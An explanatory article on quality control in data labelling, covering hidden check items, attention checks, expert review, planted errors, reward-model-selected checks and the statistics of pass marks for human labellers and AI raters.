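# Quality control for human labellers and AI raters: hidden check items, monitoring and feedback

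## How labellers and raters are checked

Data labelling means attaching judgements to raw material, either to train an AI system or to measure how well one performs. A labeller is a person paid to do this; some sources say annotator, worker or contributor. The labeller reads an item, such as a news sentence or a chatbot's answer, and returns a category, a score or a preference between two answers. An AI model can do the same work. A model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person is a model rater, which researchers often call an LLM (large language model) judge.

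Comparing two answers is a common form of the task. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where a volunteer types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The votes feed a public leaderboard. Developers also pay labellers to make such comparisons and use the results to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

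### What the buyer cannot see

People who pay for labels can't see how much effort went into them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for a contract in which one side pays for work it cannot observe. In one version of its model, a labeller reads some share of the items properly and guesses at random on the rest. If the items have two options and clear answers, a labeller who guesses on half of them is still right about 75% of the time, because about half the guesses are correct. Such a labeller may be satisficing, which means doing only enough for the buyer to accept the work.

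Preference labels make the problem worse because two careful people can prefer different answers, so an odd-looking label is weak evidence of careless work. The buyer also can't judge labellers by the finished chatbot, because its performance is known only late and reflects many people's work, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs*.

Bad labels harm training because the reward model learns from them too. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the expected training loss on an item as (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true preference, plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones, where ρ is the chance that the item's label is wrong. Training reduces the whole sum, so the model fits the mistake when ρ is large. RLHF then amplifies the mistake, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the reward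 model overrates.

Random errors do less damage than one might expect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which half of a reward model's training labels were arbitrary. Accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Arbitrary labels pull in no consistent direction, so the model can still learn from the good half. This does not apply to errors that lean one way. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of labellers who value emotional validation and may favour a comforting answer even when it is worse.

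Pan and colleagues ran software that detects labelling errors over five public preference datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. A flagged label is suspicious but not proven wrong, and some flags probably reflect honest differences of taste. In the dataset labelled entirely by an AI model, the software flagged 6.1% of the labels, so replacing people with a model does not remove the problem.

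Bad labels affect evaluations differently, because rankings often depend on small margins. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 Arena votes and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. None of the three was near the top, and together they appeared in under a tenth of the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that deleting 0.003% of the votes, about two of them, could change which model came first. They chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so ordinary carelessness would have to affect many more votes to do the same. Rankings based on model raters' preferences were no more robust as a group. Rankings from MT-bench,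 which uses expert labellers and carefully written prompts, were more robust.

### One job from start to finish

The usual way to measure raters on labelling platforms is to mix check items, whose correct answers the buyer already knows, into their ordinary work. Check items are also called gold, golden questions, control questions or test questions.

*Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations* (2019) describes a small job on the platform CrowdFlower to label the order of events in 25 CNN news articles. Five labellers judged each pair of events, and the researchers kept the majority's answer. They paid one cent per answer, and the whole job took about 15 hours and cost about $500. CrowdFlower drew its checks from a set of pairs that experts had labelled in advance. Labellers had to score above 70% on a quiz to join, and they faced more checks, without notice, during the work. CrowdFlower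 automatically removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%, and the researchers discarded all of that person's labels, including the earlier ones.

The labellers who survived had an accuracy of 87% on the expert set. That figure probably flatters them a little, because the same checks decided who stayed, and a person with a lucky run was more likely to stay. (How far luck can move a score is a matter of statistics, and the number of checks governs it.)

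CrowdFlower later became Figure Eight and then part of Appen, whose help pages describe the rest of the process. The entry quiz consists entirely of check items, and a labeller who fails it is not paid and can never enter that job, according to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*. Those who pass work through pages of five to ten items. One item on each page is a check, and Appen's *Quality Management* says that labellers do not know which. Each person sees a given check only once, so the number of checks limits how much work one person can do. If a job has fifteen checks and ten items to a page, the quiz uses ten checks and the other five last for five pages, which contain 45 ordinary items.

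After each check, the platform compares the labeller's answer with the buyer's and updates a running score. A labeller who answers wrongly sees the buyer's explanation of the right answer. Appen recommends using these explanations to convey rules in more depth than the instructions do. Visible gold is a check that looks like ordinary work until the labeller answers it, then shows the correct answer and a score. If the buyer turns this feedback off, the item becomes a hidden check, and the labeller cannot tell it from ordinary work and sees no result.

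The buyer's answer to a check item is sometimes wrong. Labellers can contest an item, and Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* tells buyers to review closely any that many people contest or get wrong. If the buyer corrects or disables the item, the platform recalculates the scores, and people who failed because of it can go back to work. This reverses some false removals, meaning exclusions of adequate labellers through bad luck or faulty check items, but it doesn't help those removed through bad luck.

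When a removal stands, Appen leaves that person's labels out of the results and has someone with a passing score redo the items. This is expensive, as Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) note in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. It also wastes correct answers, because a labeller whose true accuracy is 65% got most of the items right. Jin and colleagues describe the alternative of keeping every label and letting several people's answers to the same item outweigh the bad ones. Platforms also differ on pay. In *What happens when I submit a task*, Neevo promises to pay removed labellers for every valid task they submitted, and says that a block from one job does not affect access to others.

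A running score doesn't show the direction of a rater's errors. When a rater judges whether answers are harmful, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the rater marks harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that the rater marks harmless. If one answer in ten is harmful, a labeller who marks everything harmless scores 90% with a sensitivity of zero. On a marking scale, the comparable fault is severity, a consistent tendency to score lower than a reference standard.

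Effort decline is a fall in a labeller's care, either as a job goes on or as single items demand more work. Drift is a change over time in how a rater, human or model, scores the same material. An operator can check a model rater for drift by having it rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled, at intervals. Comparing the model's scores with the human labels also lets the operator estimate the model's errors and correct for them.

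### What the other methods catch and miss

Check items suit work with definite answers. Where reasonable people differ over the answer, a check measures whether the labeller shares the buyer's opinion. Someone has to prepare the answers in advance, but the checks then reveal both carelessness and misunderstanding as soon as the labeller responds. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a Bloomberg guide that draws on a workshop of more than 30 project managers, recommends that at least 5% of items be checks, and more when labellers are inexperienced. It also recommends that the checks be representative of the real data, which takes time to arrange.

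An attention check takes less work to prepare than a real check item. It tells the labeller which answer to give ("select Response 2"), so it tests reading but not judgement. It catches simple bots and people who click without looking, but misses anyone who follows the instruction and then judges other items badly or lazily. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods with 90 labellers, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half the labellers got real check items, and half got the same two items with an instruction added. With real checks, labellers who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining items and those who failed on 81.1%. With instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The real checks separated good labellers from bad ones better, with a gap in accuracy of 11 points rather than 7. But each labeller's accuracy was measured on only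 seven items, so one answer changes it by 14 points, and the experiment supports the direction of the difference more than its size.

A buyer can check labellers without known answers by giving the same item to several people and seeing who differs from the rest. In the CrowdFlower job, 78% of individual answers matched the majority's, which slightly overstates agreement because each answer also counts towards the majority. Peer prediction is a more elaborate method that scores labellers by how informative their answers are about other labellers' answers. Disagreement is a good way to spot a lone careless worker or an ambiguous instruction, but it doesn't work as a filter on subjective material. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their scores ran from −12 to 27,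 so a buyer who removed labellers for disagreeing would have had grounds to remove all four.

Agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that everyone makes. If four of five labellers misread an instruction in the same way, the majority label is wrong, and the one who understood it appears to be the least accurate. Jin and colleagues state that majority voting works only when most of the crowd is reliable. Similarly, several model raters that all favour long answers would agree with each other and make the same errors. Tseng and colleagues therefore advise managers to review some of the items on which everyone agreed.

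To test a labeller's self-consistency, the buyer gives them the same item twice and compares the answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose this for preference data because it allows labellers to disagree with one another as long as each is consistent. Someone who answers a two-option item at random will match their earlier answer only half the time, but careful people are not perfectly consistent either. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had 16 labellers repeat four language tasks after two weeks, and they matched their own earlier labels about 74% of the time. Those items had already divided people, so the figure should be higher for easier work. If an item is repeated sooner, labellers may answer from memory. The method also misses consistent errors. A labeller who misunderstands the task in the same way twice gets a perfect score, as does one who always picks the first answer, unless the buyer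 swaps the order of the options.

Expert review of a sample can find mistakes that the other methods miss, including mistakes that labellers share, and the expert can explain what went wrong. It needs no preparation, but it is slow, and if the sample is random, the expert spends much of the time on work that was fine. When people's preferences differ, expert review also has trouble distinguishing careful labellers from those who flip a coin. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a careful labeller's choice is a random draw from the population. If the expert's choice is another such draw, the two agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A coin-flipper agrees with the expert 50% of the time, so it takes many reviewed items to tell the two labellers apart.

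### Measuring, teaching and motivating

Platforms can use check items to measure labellers' accuracy. They can also use them to teach, by showing labellers the right answer and the reason for it, and to motivate labellers to take care, by letting them know that pay or continued work depends on the checks. Platforms tend to combine these three uses, but a design that is good for one can be bad for another.

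Showing labellers the correct answer to a check item helps them learn, but it makes the item less reliable as a measure of quality because they can pass the answer on to others. Appen offers the option to hide answers for this reason, but warns that labellers then lose the chance to learn. Other kinds of help also interfere with measurement, and Tseng and colleagues suggest limiting real-time questions from labellers when check items are used to assess quality. A score that includes the learning period also mixes early errors with later competence, so a labeller who has just understood the task may be removed because of it.

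Labellers must know about the checks to be motivated by them, but the checks only measure their usual work if they treat check items like any others. Hiding which items are checks partly solves this, though labellers can still aim for the pass mark. In the analysis by Liu, Cai and colleagues, a labeller who earns a bonus for passing gains little from working far above the mark. With the mark fixed, more checks make the result more predictable, and the labeller's best level of effort falls towards what is just enough to pass.

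## Choosing and hiding check items

A labeller's score on check items is useful to a buyer only if it predicts the quality of their ordinary work. For that, the answer keys have to be right, the checks have to look like the other items in the queue, and the set has to include the hard and rare cases that appear in the real data. Labellers also need a way to dispute wrong keys. Meeting all these requirements at once is difficult, mainly because the items with the most certain answers tend to be easy.

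### Certain answers

Liu and colleagues give an example of a bad check from a public preference dataset. The prompt asks for the history of the bed, and both answers go from simple early platforms to modern beds. If careful people split evenly over such a pair, a careful labeller and one who answers at random will each match the answer key half the time. The check then can't be used to tell them apart, and any bonus that depended on it would be awarded by chance.

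*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that many labelling tasks have no certain answers. One remedy is to accept more than one answer to a check item. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* gives the example of rating the sentiment of a tweet, where the buyer can accept both "slightly positive" and "highly positive". The check then catches only people who are clearly wrong, and a random answer is more likely to pass. On a five-point scale with two accepted answers, it passes 40% of the time instead of 20%.

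A buyer can also grade only part of an item. Appen's platform scores labellers only on the questions the buyer has answered, so a buyer can still use an item with one clear question and two debatable ones as a check by answering only the clear one.

Free text is harder to check because two good answers may look quite different, so a score depends on the comparison method as well as the key. Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes a system for three labellers who work on calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. They transcribe each call, translate it into English and extract facts such as the diseases that the caller mentions. Two correct translations can have almost no words in common, so the system compares them using COMET, a neural model that estimates whether two texts mean the same thing. For transcripts, the system counts the characters that need correcting. For extracted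 facts, it compares the entries one by one and gives partial credit for incomplete lists. The pass marks are 85% for transcripts and 90% for translations and extracted facts, which Khan calls educated guesses. If the translation scorer is out of service, the system records the item as ungradable so that nobody gets a zero for a technical fault.

### Looking like ordinary work

To stay hidden, checks have to match ordinary items in both format and mix of answers. Matching the format is easy if the checks come from the same dataset as the work, but matching the mix of answers is harder. Appen advises buyers to have about as many checks with the answer "yes" as "no", so that a person who always gives the same answer can't pass. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which asked labellers to verify general statements that a program had derived from online databases, used both "yes" and "no" checks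 for this reason.

If one answer is much more common than the other in ordinary work, checks split evenly between the two are easier to spot. Suppose that 10% of the items in a queue are checks, and that half the checks contain a harmful answer but only one in ten ordinary items does. Then 36% of the harmful items in the queue are checks, compared with 6% of the harmless ones. A labeller who notices this has a reason to slow down when an item looks harmful and speed up otherwise. The mix also affects what labellers learn about how common each answer is. But if the checks keep the natural mix, a labeller who marks everything harmless will pass nine in ten of them. A reasonable compromise is to raise the share of harmful checks above the natural rate but keep it below half, and to score harmful and harmless checks separately.

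### Hard and rare cases

Easy checks hardly distinguish between labellers. The best evidence comes from *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014), which analysed 250,000 answers from the logs of an in-house labelling platform at Microsoft. The answers came from 3,000 people and covered 2,700 multiple-choice items, each with at least 50 answers. The items had so many answers because the platform had used them for training or quality control, so the data are directly relevant to check items. The researchers divided the labellers into nine equal groups by error rate and the items into nine groups by difficulty, then compared each group of labellers with the best one.

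| Items | Second-best group | Middle group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Middle ninth | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Hardest ninth | 19 | 29 | 50 |

*Error rate above that of the best group, in percentage points.*

The worst group of labellers was 4 points behind the best on the easiest items and 50 points behind on the hardest. A buyer who used only the easiest items would need a great many of them to tell a mediocre labeller from a good one.

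Abraham and colleagues had no independent answers, so they counted the majority's answer as correct. Their hardest items are therefore the ones where people disagreed with the majority most often, which are also the ones where the majority is most likely to be wrong. Some of the "errors" on these items may have been good answers, so the study does not show that buyers should simply pick the hardest items. The researchers also sorted people and items by the same answers they then compared, which probably exaggerates the differences a little.

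A buyer can partly avoid this conflict by choosing items that are hard for labellers but still have a certain answer. For example, a doctor may be sure of a drug name on a muffled recording when most labellers are not. Items like this make the best checks, but someone with more knowledge or time has to find them and settle their answers.

Rare cases need deliberate selection too. If one item in a hundred involves self-harm, a random draw of 50 checks has a 61% chance of including none. The labeller's score would then not cover the cases the buyer may care about most. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* recommends that an entry test cover the different kinds of question in the job and be hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions.

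### Wrong answer keys

A wrong key penalises labellers who give the right answer. On a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of 70%, a labeller can make three mistakes and still pass, but one wrong key reduces that to two for everyone who answers that item correctly. Wrong keys also shrink the measured differences between labellers. If 5% of the keys to two-option items are wrong, a labeller whose true accuracy is 90% can expect to score 86%, while someone who guesses at random can still expect 50%. The effect is probably worse in practice, because wrong keys will be more common among hard items, where good labellers have most of their advantage.

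A high failure rate alone doesn't show that an item's answer key is wrong. The table from the Microsoft data implies that a buyer who discarded every commonly missed item would lose the most informative checks. It is better to compare labellers who do well on the other checks with those who do poorly. The stronger group should also do better on this item, and if they do worse, the key is probably wrong.

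Labellers' objections are the other source of evidence. Appen's platform reports the share of people who missed a check and the share who contested it, along with any reasons they gave. If too many people miss and contest the checks, the platform pauses the job and emails the buyer. The buyer can also mark an item as reviewed and valid when labellers object to a correct answer key.

Labellers can dispute a wrong answer key only with visible gold, where they see the result of each check. When a check is hidden, they don't know there is anything to dispute, so a wrong key can keep lowering scores until the buyer finds it. Anyone who relies on hidden checks should therefore have a second expert review the keys. Another option is to run new items as visible gold for a while and hide only those whose keys hold up when labellers can dispute them, though by then some labellers have seen the answers.

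Platforms differ on whether to update old scores when an answer key changes. Appen recalculates them as part of its procedure for letting wrongly removed labellers return. Khan's system instead saves a copy of the answer when a check enters a labeller's batch, and permanently scores the labeller against that copy. Khan does this because the trusted people who write the keys keep editing them, and a doctor who fixes a typo next month shouldn't change a score from last week. Both concerns are sound, and a buyer can address them by keeping casual edits from changing old scores but rescoring everyone when a review finds that a key was wrong.

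### Keys from experts

Experts can label items to use as checks, but Abraham and colleagues describe this as expensive, slow and prone to error. Khan's system keeps the cost down by reusing the annotations that doctors, administrators and the most senior labeller already make on some calls in their normal work. A call automatically becomes a possible check once trusted people have written its transcript, translation and list of facts. The pool grows without anyone having to maintain it, but it contains whatever calls those people happened to work on, which may not be typical.

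Another option, mentioned in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), is to collect labels first and then ask experts to validate selected answers. Confirming an answer is quicker than producing one, but an expert who sees a proposed answer may accept it too readily.

Abraham and colleagues go further and propose starting with a small expert set, then using the labellers themselves to enlarge it. Their system sends candidate items to the more reliable labellers and keeps asking until the vote is clear enough. For an item with two options, the simplest version of the rule is to stop when

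|A − B| ≥ C√t − εt

where A and B are the numbers of votes for each option and t is the total number of votes. The square root is there because the lead in a series of coin flips tends to grow in proportion to √t, so a real preference has to produce a bigger lead than that. C sets how strict the rule is, and ε makes it give up sooner on items that are nearly tied. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, three unanimous answers are enough, but an item on which eight people have split five to three stays open.

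On a public set of 800 language items, this rule needed about six answers per item to match the accuracy of a majority vote among ten. But about 11% of the resulting answers were wrong, and using all ten votes did no better. If a buyer used these answers as the key, a labeller who made no mistakes would score 89% on average. The method is a good way to find candidate check items, but an expert needs to confirm them before they are used.

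### Planting known errors

In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson and colleagues instead proposed making new checks from items that labellers had already completed. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, people audit the existing data by hand to decide which alterations to make, and a program then applies them.

Suppose that labellers compare two chatbot answers to medical questions, and an audit finds that they often overlook wrong doses. The buyer copies an answer that experts have approved and changes 5 mg to 50 mg in the copy. A careful labeller should prefer the original. Because the buyer created the error, the buyer knows the right choice however hard the error is to spot. Planted errors can therefore provide checks that are hard but have a certain answer, which are scarce among natural items. They are also cheap to produce in quantity, since one approved answer can yield many altered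 ones.

An alteration may be easy to spot, for example if the new dose contradicts the next sentence, and labellers may learn to look for signs of editing. The altered answer may still be correct, if both doses are in normal use. The approved answer may contain an unnoticed mistake. The method also tests only for kinds of error that the buyer has thought of, so it is a poor guide to how a labeller would handle a new kind. The audits have to continue as the data change.

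In a few specialised tasks, logic can also supply answers that are certain. *Swift Linked Data Miner* used a reasoning program to find which of its statements followed logically from definitions already in the database, and made these into check items with the answer "yes".

### Letting a reward model choose

Liu and colleagues automate the selection for preference data. Their Algorithm 2 takes a pool of unlabelled pairs and has an existing reward model score both answers in each pair. If the model gives the two answers to prompt x the rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

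p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

and the certainty of the pair is the distance of that prediction from one half:

c = |p̂ − ½|

If the first answer's reward is higher by 2.2, p̂ is about 0.90 and c is 0.40. If it is higher by only 0.1, p̂ is about 0.52 and c is close to zero. The algorithm ranks the pairs by c and takes the top n as checks, using the higher-reward answer in each pair as the key. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts then filter the list.

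To see whether the model's confident choices match people's, the researchers ran a reward model on six preference datasets. On the tenth of pairs where it was most confident, it agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Two other reward models showed the same pattern. The expert filter is still needed, because this level of agreement could leave several check items in a hundred with the wrong answer key. The choice of data also somewhat favoured the method. One dataset's preferences came from GPT-4, so that test compared two models rather than a model with people. The researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer from another dataset, and removed ties from a third.

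They then tried the checks on people recruited through Prolific, in the comparison with instructed attention checks described earlier. The two real checks were pairs with a predicted preference above 0.9999. All 90 labellers had a base payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by getting both checks right. The labellers were told in advance, in the task description, that the bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions.

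Labellers who passed the real checks were 11 points more accurate than those who failed them, compared with 7 points for the instructed checks. Part of that difference may be due to a flaw in one of the instructed checks. The general instruction was to choose the safer response, but this check required labellers to select a response that recommends posting hurtful comments about a former partner. Careful labellers who kept to the general instruction would have failed it, which narrows the accuracy gap for instructed checks. The seven real checks were also unusually clear, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which another reward model was at least 90% sure of the recorded preference. The experiment therefore did not test how real checks perform on harder items.

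Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger gap means real checks influence labellers' behaviour more, but their design can't show that. Suppose two-thirds of the labellers passed in each half of the experiment. Given the accuracy of those who passed and those who failed, overall accuracy on the ordinary items would be 88.5% with real checks and 88.0% with instructed ones, which is practically the same. The real checks would have sorted people better without making anyone more careful. Testing whether checks improve work would require a group without them, but every labeller in this experiment had both checks and a bonus.

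### Too easy, or biased

Algorithm 2 picks items from the extreme end of the range, where the model rates one answer much better than the other. Liu and colleagues say that checks should follow the same distribution as the rest of the data, but their method does this only for format, not difficulty. The Microsoft data suggest that such easy items will do little to distinguish average labellers from excellent ones. However, two extremely clear pairs were enough to produce an 11-point gap on Prolific, so easy checks can be useful where many people don't read the items properly. They are less likely to help with trained specialists, since nearly all of them will pass.

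Bias in the model is the more serious problem, because a reward model can be very confident in a wrong answer. If it overrates long answers, the pairs it is most certain about will tend to match a long answer against a short one, and the answer keys will favour the long one. A labeller who correctly prefers a short, accurate answer then fails the check. The buyer removes that person and keeps the people who share the model's bias. If their labels train the next reward model, it will learn the same bias, which will now appear to have human support.

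The expert filter is the main protection, provided the experts judge each pair before they see the model's choice. A buyer could also select items using a model unrelated to the one in training, or make sure that the shorter answer is the correct one in a reasonable share of the checks. Neither measure would catch a bias that both models share and the buyer hasn't thought of, so it makes sense to use model-selected items as a cheap screen for carelessness and rely on expert keys and planted errors for the harder part of the test.

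### How many checks to use

Published advice on what share of items should be checks varies by a factor of six. A higher share costs more because the buyer pays for answers to checks as well as for ordinary labels.

| Source | Checks as a share of items | Extra answers per 100 ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | At least 5% | 5 or more |
| Khan | 3 in each batch of 30 (10%) | 11 |
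| *Swift Linked Data Miner* | 10–20% | 11–25 |
| Appen, with five items to a page | 1 in 5 (20%) | 25 |
| Bragg and colleagues | 10–30%, as the usual practice | 11–43 |

The figure that *Swift Linked Data Miner* repeats is the share of checks in the whole dataset, while Tseng and colleagues refer to the share in each labeller's queue. The two can differ widely. In a job with 5,000 ordinary items and 50 checks, checks make up about 1% of the dataset, but every labeller may see one on each page of ten items, which is 10% of their queue.

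The share of check items matters less than the number each person completes, because that number determines how precisely their accuracy can be estimated. If 5% of items are checks, someone who labels 40 items answers two checks, and someone who labels 2,000 answers a hundred. Khan's labellers can take at most two batches a day, so each answers up to six checks a day, or thirty in a five-day week. That is workable for permanent staff but would be much too slow for a crowd in which most people leave within the hour.

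Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, criticise the usual practice of using a fixed share of check items as arbitrary. It keeps testing labellers who have already proved reliable and ignores how many labellers are careless. Their controller decides at each step whether to give a labeller a check item, give them an ordinary item, or replace them. It tests labellers less as evidence of their reliability grows. In their experiments, it usually did better than the fixed policies that most buyers use.

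Tseng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from managers' experience. They say that a crowd may need the same high level of checking throughout, because new people keep arriving, whereas vendors' staff and employees may need less once their work has proved good. They also advise going above 5% when most items need no label. In such jobs, a person who skips everything looks much like one who reads everything and finds nothing, and managers can tell them apart only by using check items that do need a label.

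A sensible default is to test labellers heavily at the start and less often later, without stopping entirely. A labeller's care may change, and only the remaining checks would detect it.

### Renewing the pool

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that when a buyer keeps reusing a small pool of checks, labellers who share information can learn to recognise them. Individual labellers also remember checks they have seen. Appen advises against using the same checks in several jobs because long-term labellers may learn the answers to the ones they got wrong.

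The first defence is a large enough pool of checks. Appen recommends 50 to 100 per job, and Liu and colleagues suggest between a few tens and a hundred. On Appen's platform, each person sees a check only once. With a ten-question quiz and pages of ten items, one of them a check, a pool of 50 lets one labeller complete 360 ordinary items, and a pool of 100 allows 810. The pool must therefore be large enough for the busiest labeller. At six checks a day, a pool of 100 lasts one person just over three working weeks.

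After that the buyer has to add new checks. Tseng and colleagues recommend doing so regularly, so that labellers keep meeting ones they haven't seen. Planted errors and Khan's automatically growing pool make this easy. If experts make every check, the supply tends to run out, and buyers are then tempted to reuse old ones.

If reuse is unavoidable, Appen suggests keeping some of the pool as hidden checks. These can't appear in the entry quiz, and Appen's guide to creating them says they don't affect a labeller's score or lead to removal. The buyer has to work out the results by hand from a full report of the job, so hidden checks are too slow for catching bad work as it happens, but they are useful as an independent comparison. If a person scores 95% on the visible checks and 75% on the hidden ones, and the two sets are equally difficult, the visible ones have probably leaked.

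Buyers also need to retire old checks. A check may have worn out if its pass rate rises over time while the pass rate on new checks of similar difficulty stays level. If both rise, labellers may be getting better at the job. A change in the guidelines is another reason to retire a check. Tseng and colleagues distinguish clarifications, which leave existing labels valid, from modifications, which contradict earlier rules and can invalidate labels made under them. Answer keys are labels too, so after a modification the buyer should review every key that the new rule affects before using it again. Otherwise, labellers who follow the new instructions will fail the checks.

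## Estimating accuracy from a small number of checks

A labeller who gets 18 of 20 check items right scores 90%, but their accuracy on ordinary work could plausibly be 75% or 95%. To calculate this uncertainty, statisticians treat each check as an independent draw with the same probability p of a right answer, where p is the labeller's true accuracy. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution. Real items differ in difficulty, but the model is a reasonable approximation if each labeller gets a random selection from a large pool, in which case p is their average accuracy over the pool.

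### The margin of error

The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the score and n the number of checks. It works badly when there are few checks. For 18 out of 20 it gives a range of 77% to 103%, and for a perfect score the range has no width, which wrongly implies that the labeller never makes mistakes. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true value. When the true value is one half, the interval contains it 95.1% of the time with a sample of 17 but only 91.9% of the time with a sample of 40, so a larger sample doesn't reliably help.

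For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that gives very similar results. The Wilson interval for x right answers is

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The first part moves the estimate towards one half, and it does this more strongly when there are few checks. For 18 out of 20, the centre is 84% and the margin is 14 points, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, gives similar advice for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

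| Checks answered correctly | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many checks. Comparing two people is harder because both scores are uncertain. A buyer would need nearly 700 checks per person for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a labeller who is 90% accurate and one who is 85% accurate. A few dozen checks are enough to identify someone who is guessing, but not to rank a group of competent people.

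### Pass marks and false removal

Suppose a buyer wants labellers who are at least 70% accurate and removes anyone who gets fewer than 7 of 10 checks right. A labeller whose true accuracy is 80% has a 12% chance of being wrongly removed, and one whose true accuracy is 60% has a 38% chance of being wrongly kept.

| Checks | Pass mark | 80% accurate labeller fails | 60% accurate labeller passes |
|---|---|---|---|
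| 10 | 6 | 3% | 63% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 38% |
| 10 | 8 | 32% | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 25% |
| 50 | 35 | 3% | 10% |

Changing the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other, while using more checks reduces both. The table assumes a single test, so it understates false removals on platforms that compare a running score with the pass mark after every check, because a good labeller could fall below the mark by chance at any of those comparisons.

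The share of removed labellers who were adequate also depends on how many were adequate to begin with. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labellers are 80% accurate, which is adequate, and the other 100 are 60% accurate. The ten-check test with a pass mark of 7 removes about 109 adequate labellers and 62 inadequate ones, so nearly two-thirds of those removed are adequate. With 50 checks and the same 70% pass mark, it removes about 28 adequate labellers and 90 inadequate ones, and the adequate share falls to under a quarter.

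In this crowd, a labeller who gets 6 out of 10 checks right still has a 76% chance of belonging to the better group, while one who gets 2 right has a 6% chance. It would be sensible to remove the second labeller at once and give the first more checks. This adds few checks overall because only borderline labellers need them.

### When one answer is much more common

Even an exact accuracy figure can rank labellers in the wrong order. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, gives the example of sorting websites for advertisers when 85% of the sites suit a general audience and 15% are pornographic. One labeller marks every site "general" without looking. Another looks at each site and is right 80% of the time on both kinds. A confusion matrix shows how often a labeller gives each answer for each true category, and this table sets the two labellers' matrices side by side:

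| True category | Lazy labeller says "general" | Lazy labeller says "porn" | Careful labeller says "general" | Careful labeller says "porn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Pornographic | 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The lazy labeller is wrong on 15% of the sites and the careful one on 20%, so with a pass mark of 82%, the lazy labeller would pass and the careful one would fail. Ipeirotis found a real labeller who behaved much like the lazy one, marking 99% of pornographic sites as suitable for everyone.

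Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, write the relationship as

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

where prevalence is the share of items that are truly positive. They propose a score that does not depend on prevalence, (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². It is 0 for the lazy labeller, whose answers carry no information, and 0.36 for the careful one. A labeller who reverses every answer scores a perfect 1. This is deliberate, since a buyer who notices the pattern can reverse the labels back.

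Ipeirotis gives a less extreme case of useful errors. The chief executive of AdSafe, a company that helped advertisers avoid unsuitable pages, sorted sites into four categories but was too strict, rating 80% of general-audience sites as needing parental guidance and every parental-guidance site as restricted. If 85% of sites are general and each of the other three categories makes up 5%, this person is wrong 73% of the time, and a simple pass mark would have removed them. But every site they rated "parental guidance" was a general one, so a buyer can read that label as "general". Only the "restricted" ratings remain ambiguous, which leaves an error rate of 5%.

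The formula also shows how to interpret scores on a check set that contains a higher proportion of rare cases than the real work does. Suppose half the checks are harmful answers, and a labeller has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They will score about 78% on the checks. If only a tenth of the ordinary items are harmful, their accuracy on the job will be about 92%, though they will still miss four in ten harmful answers.

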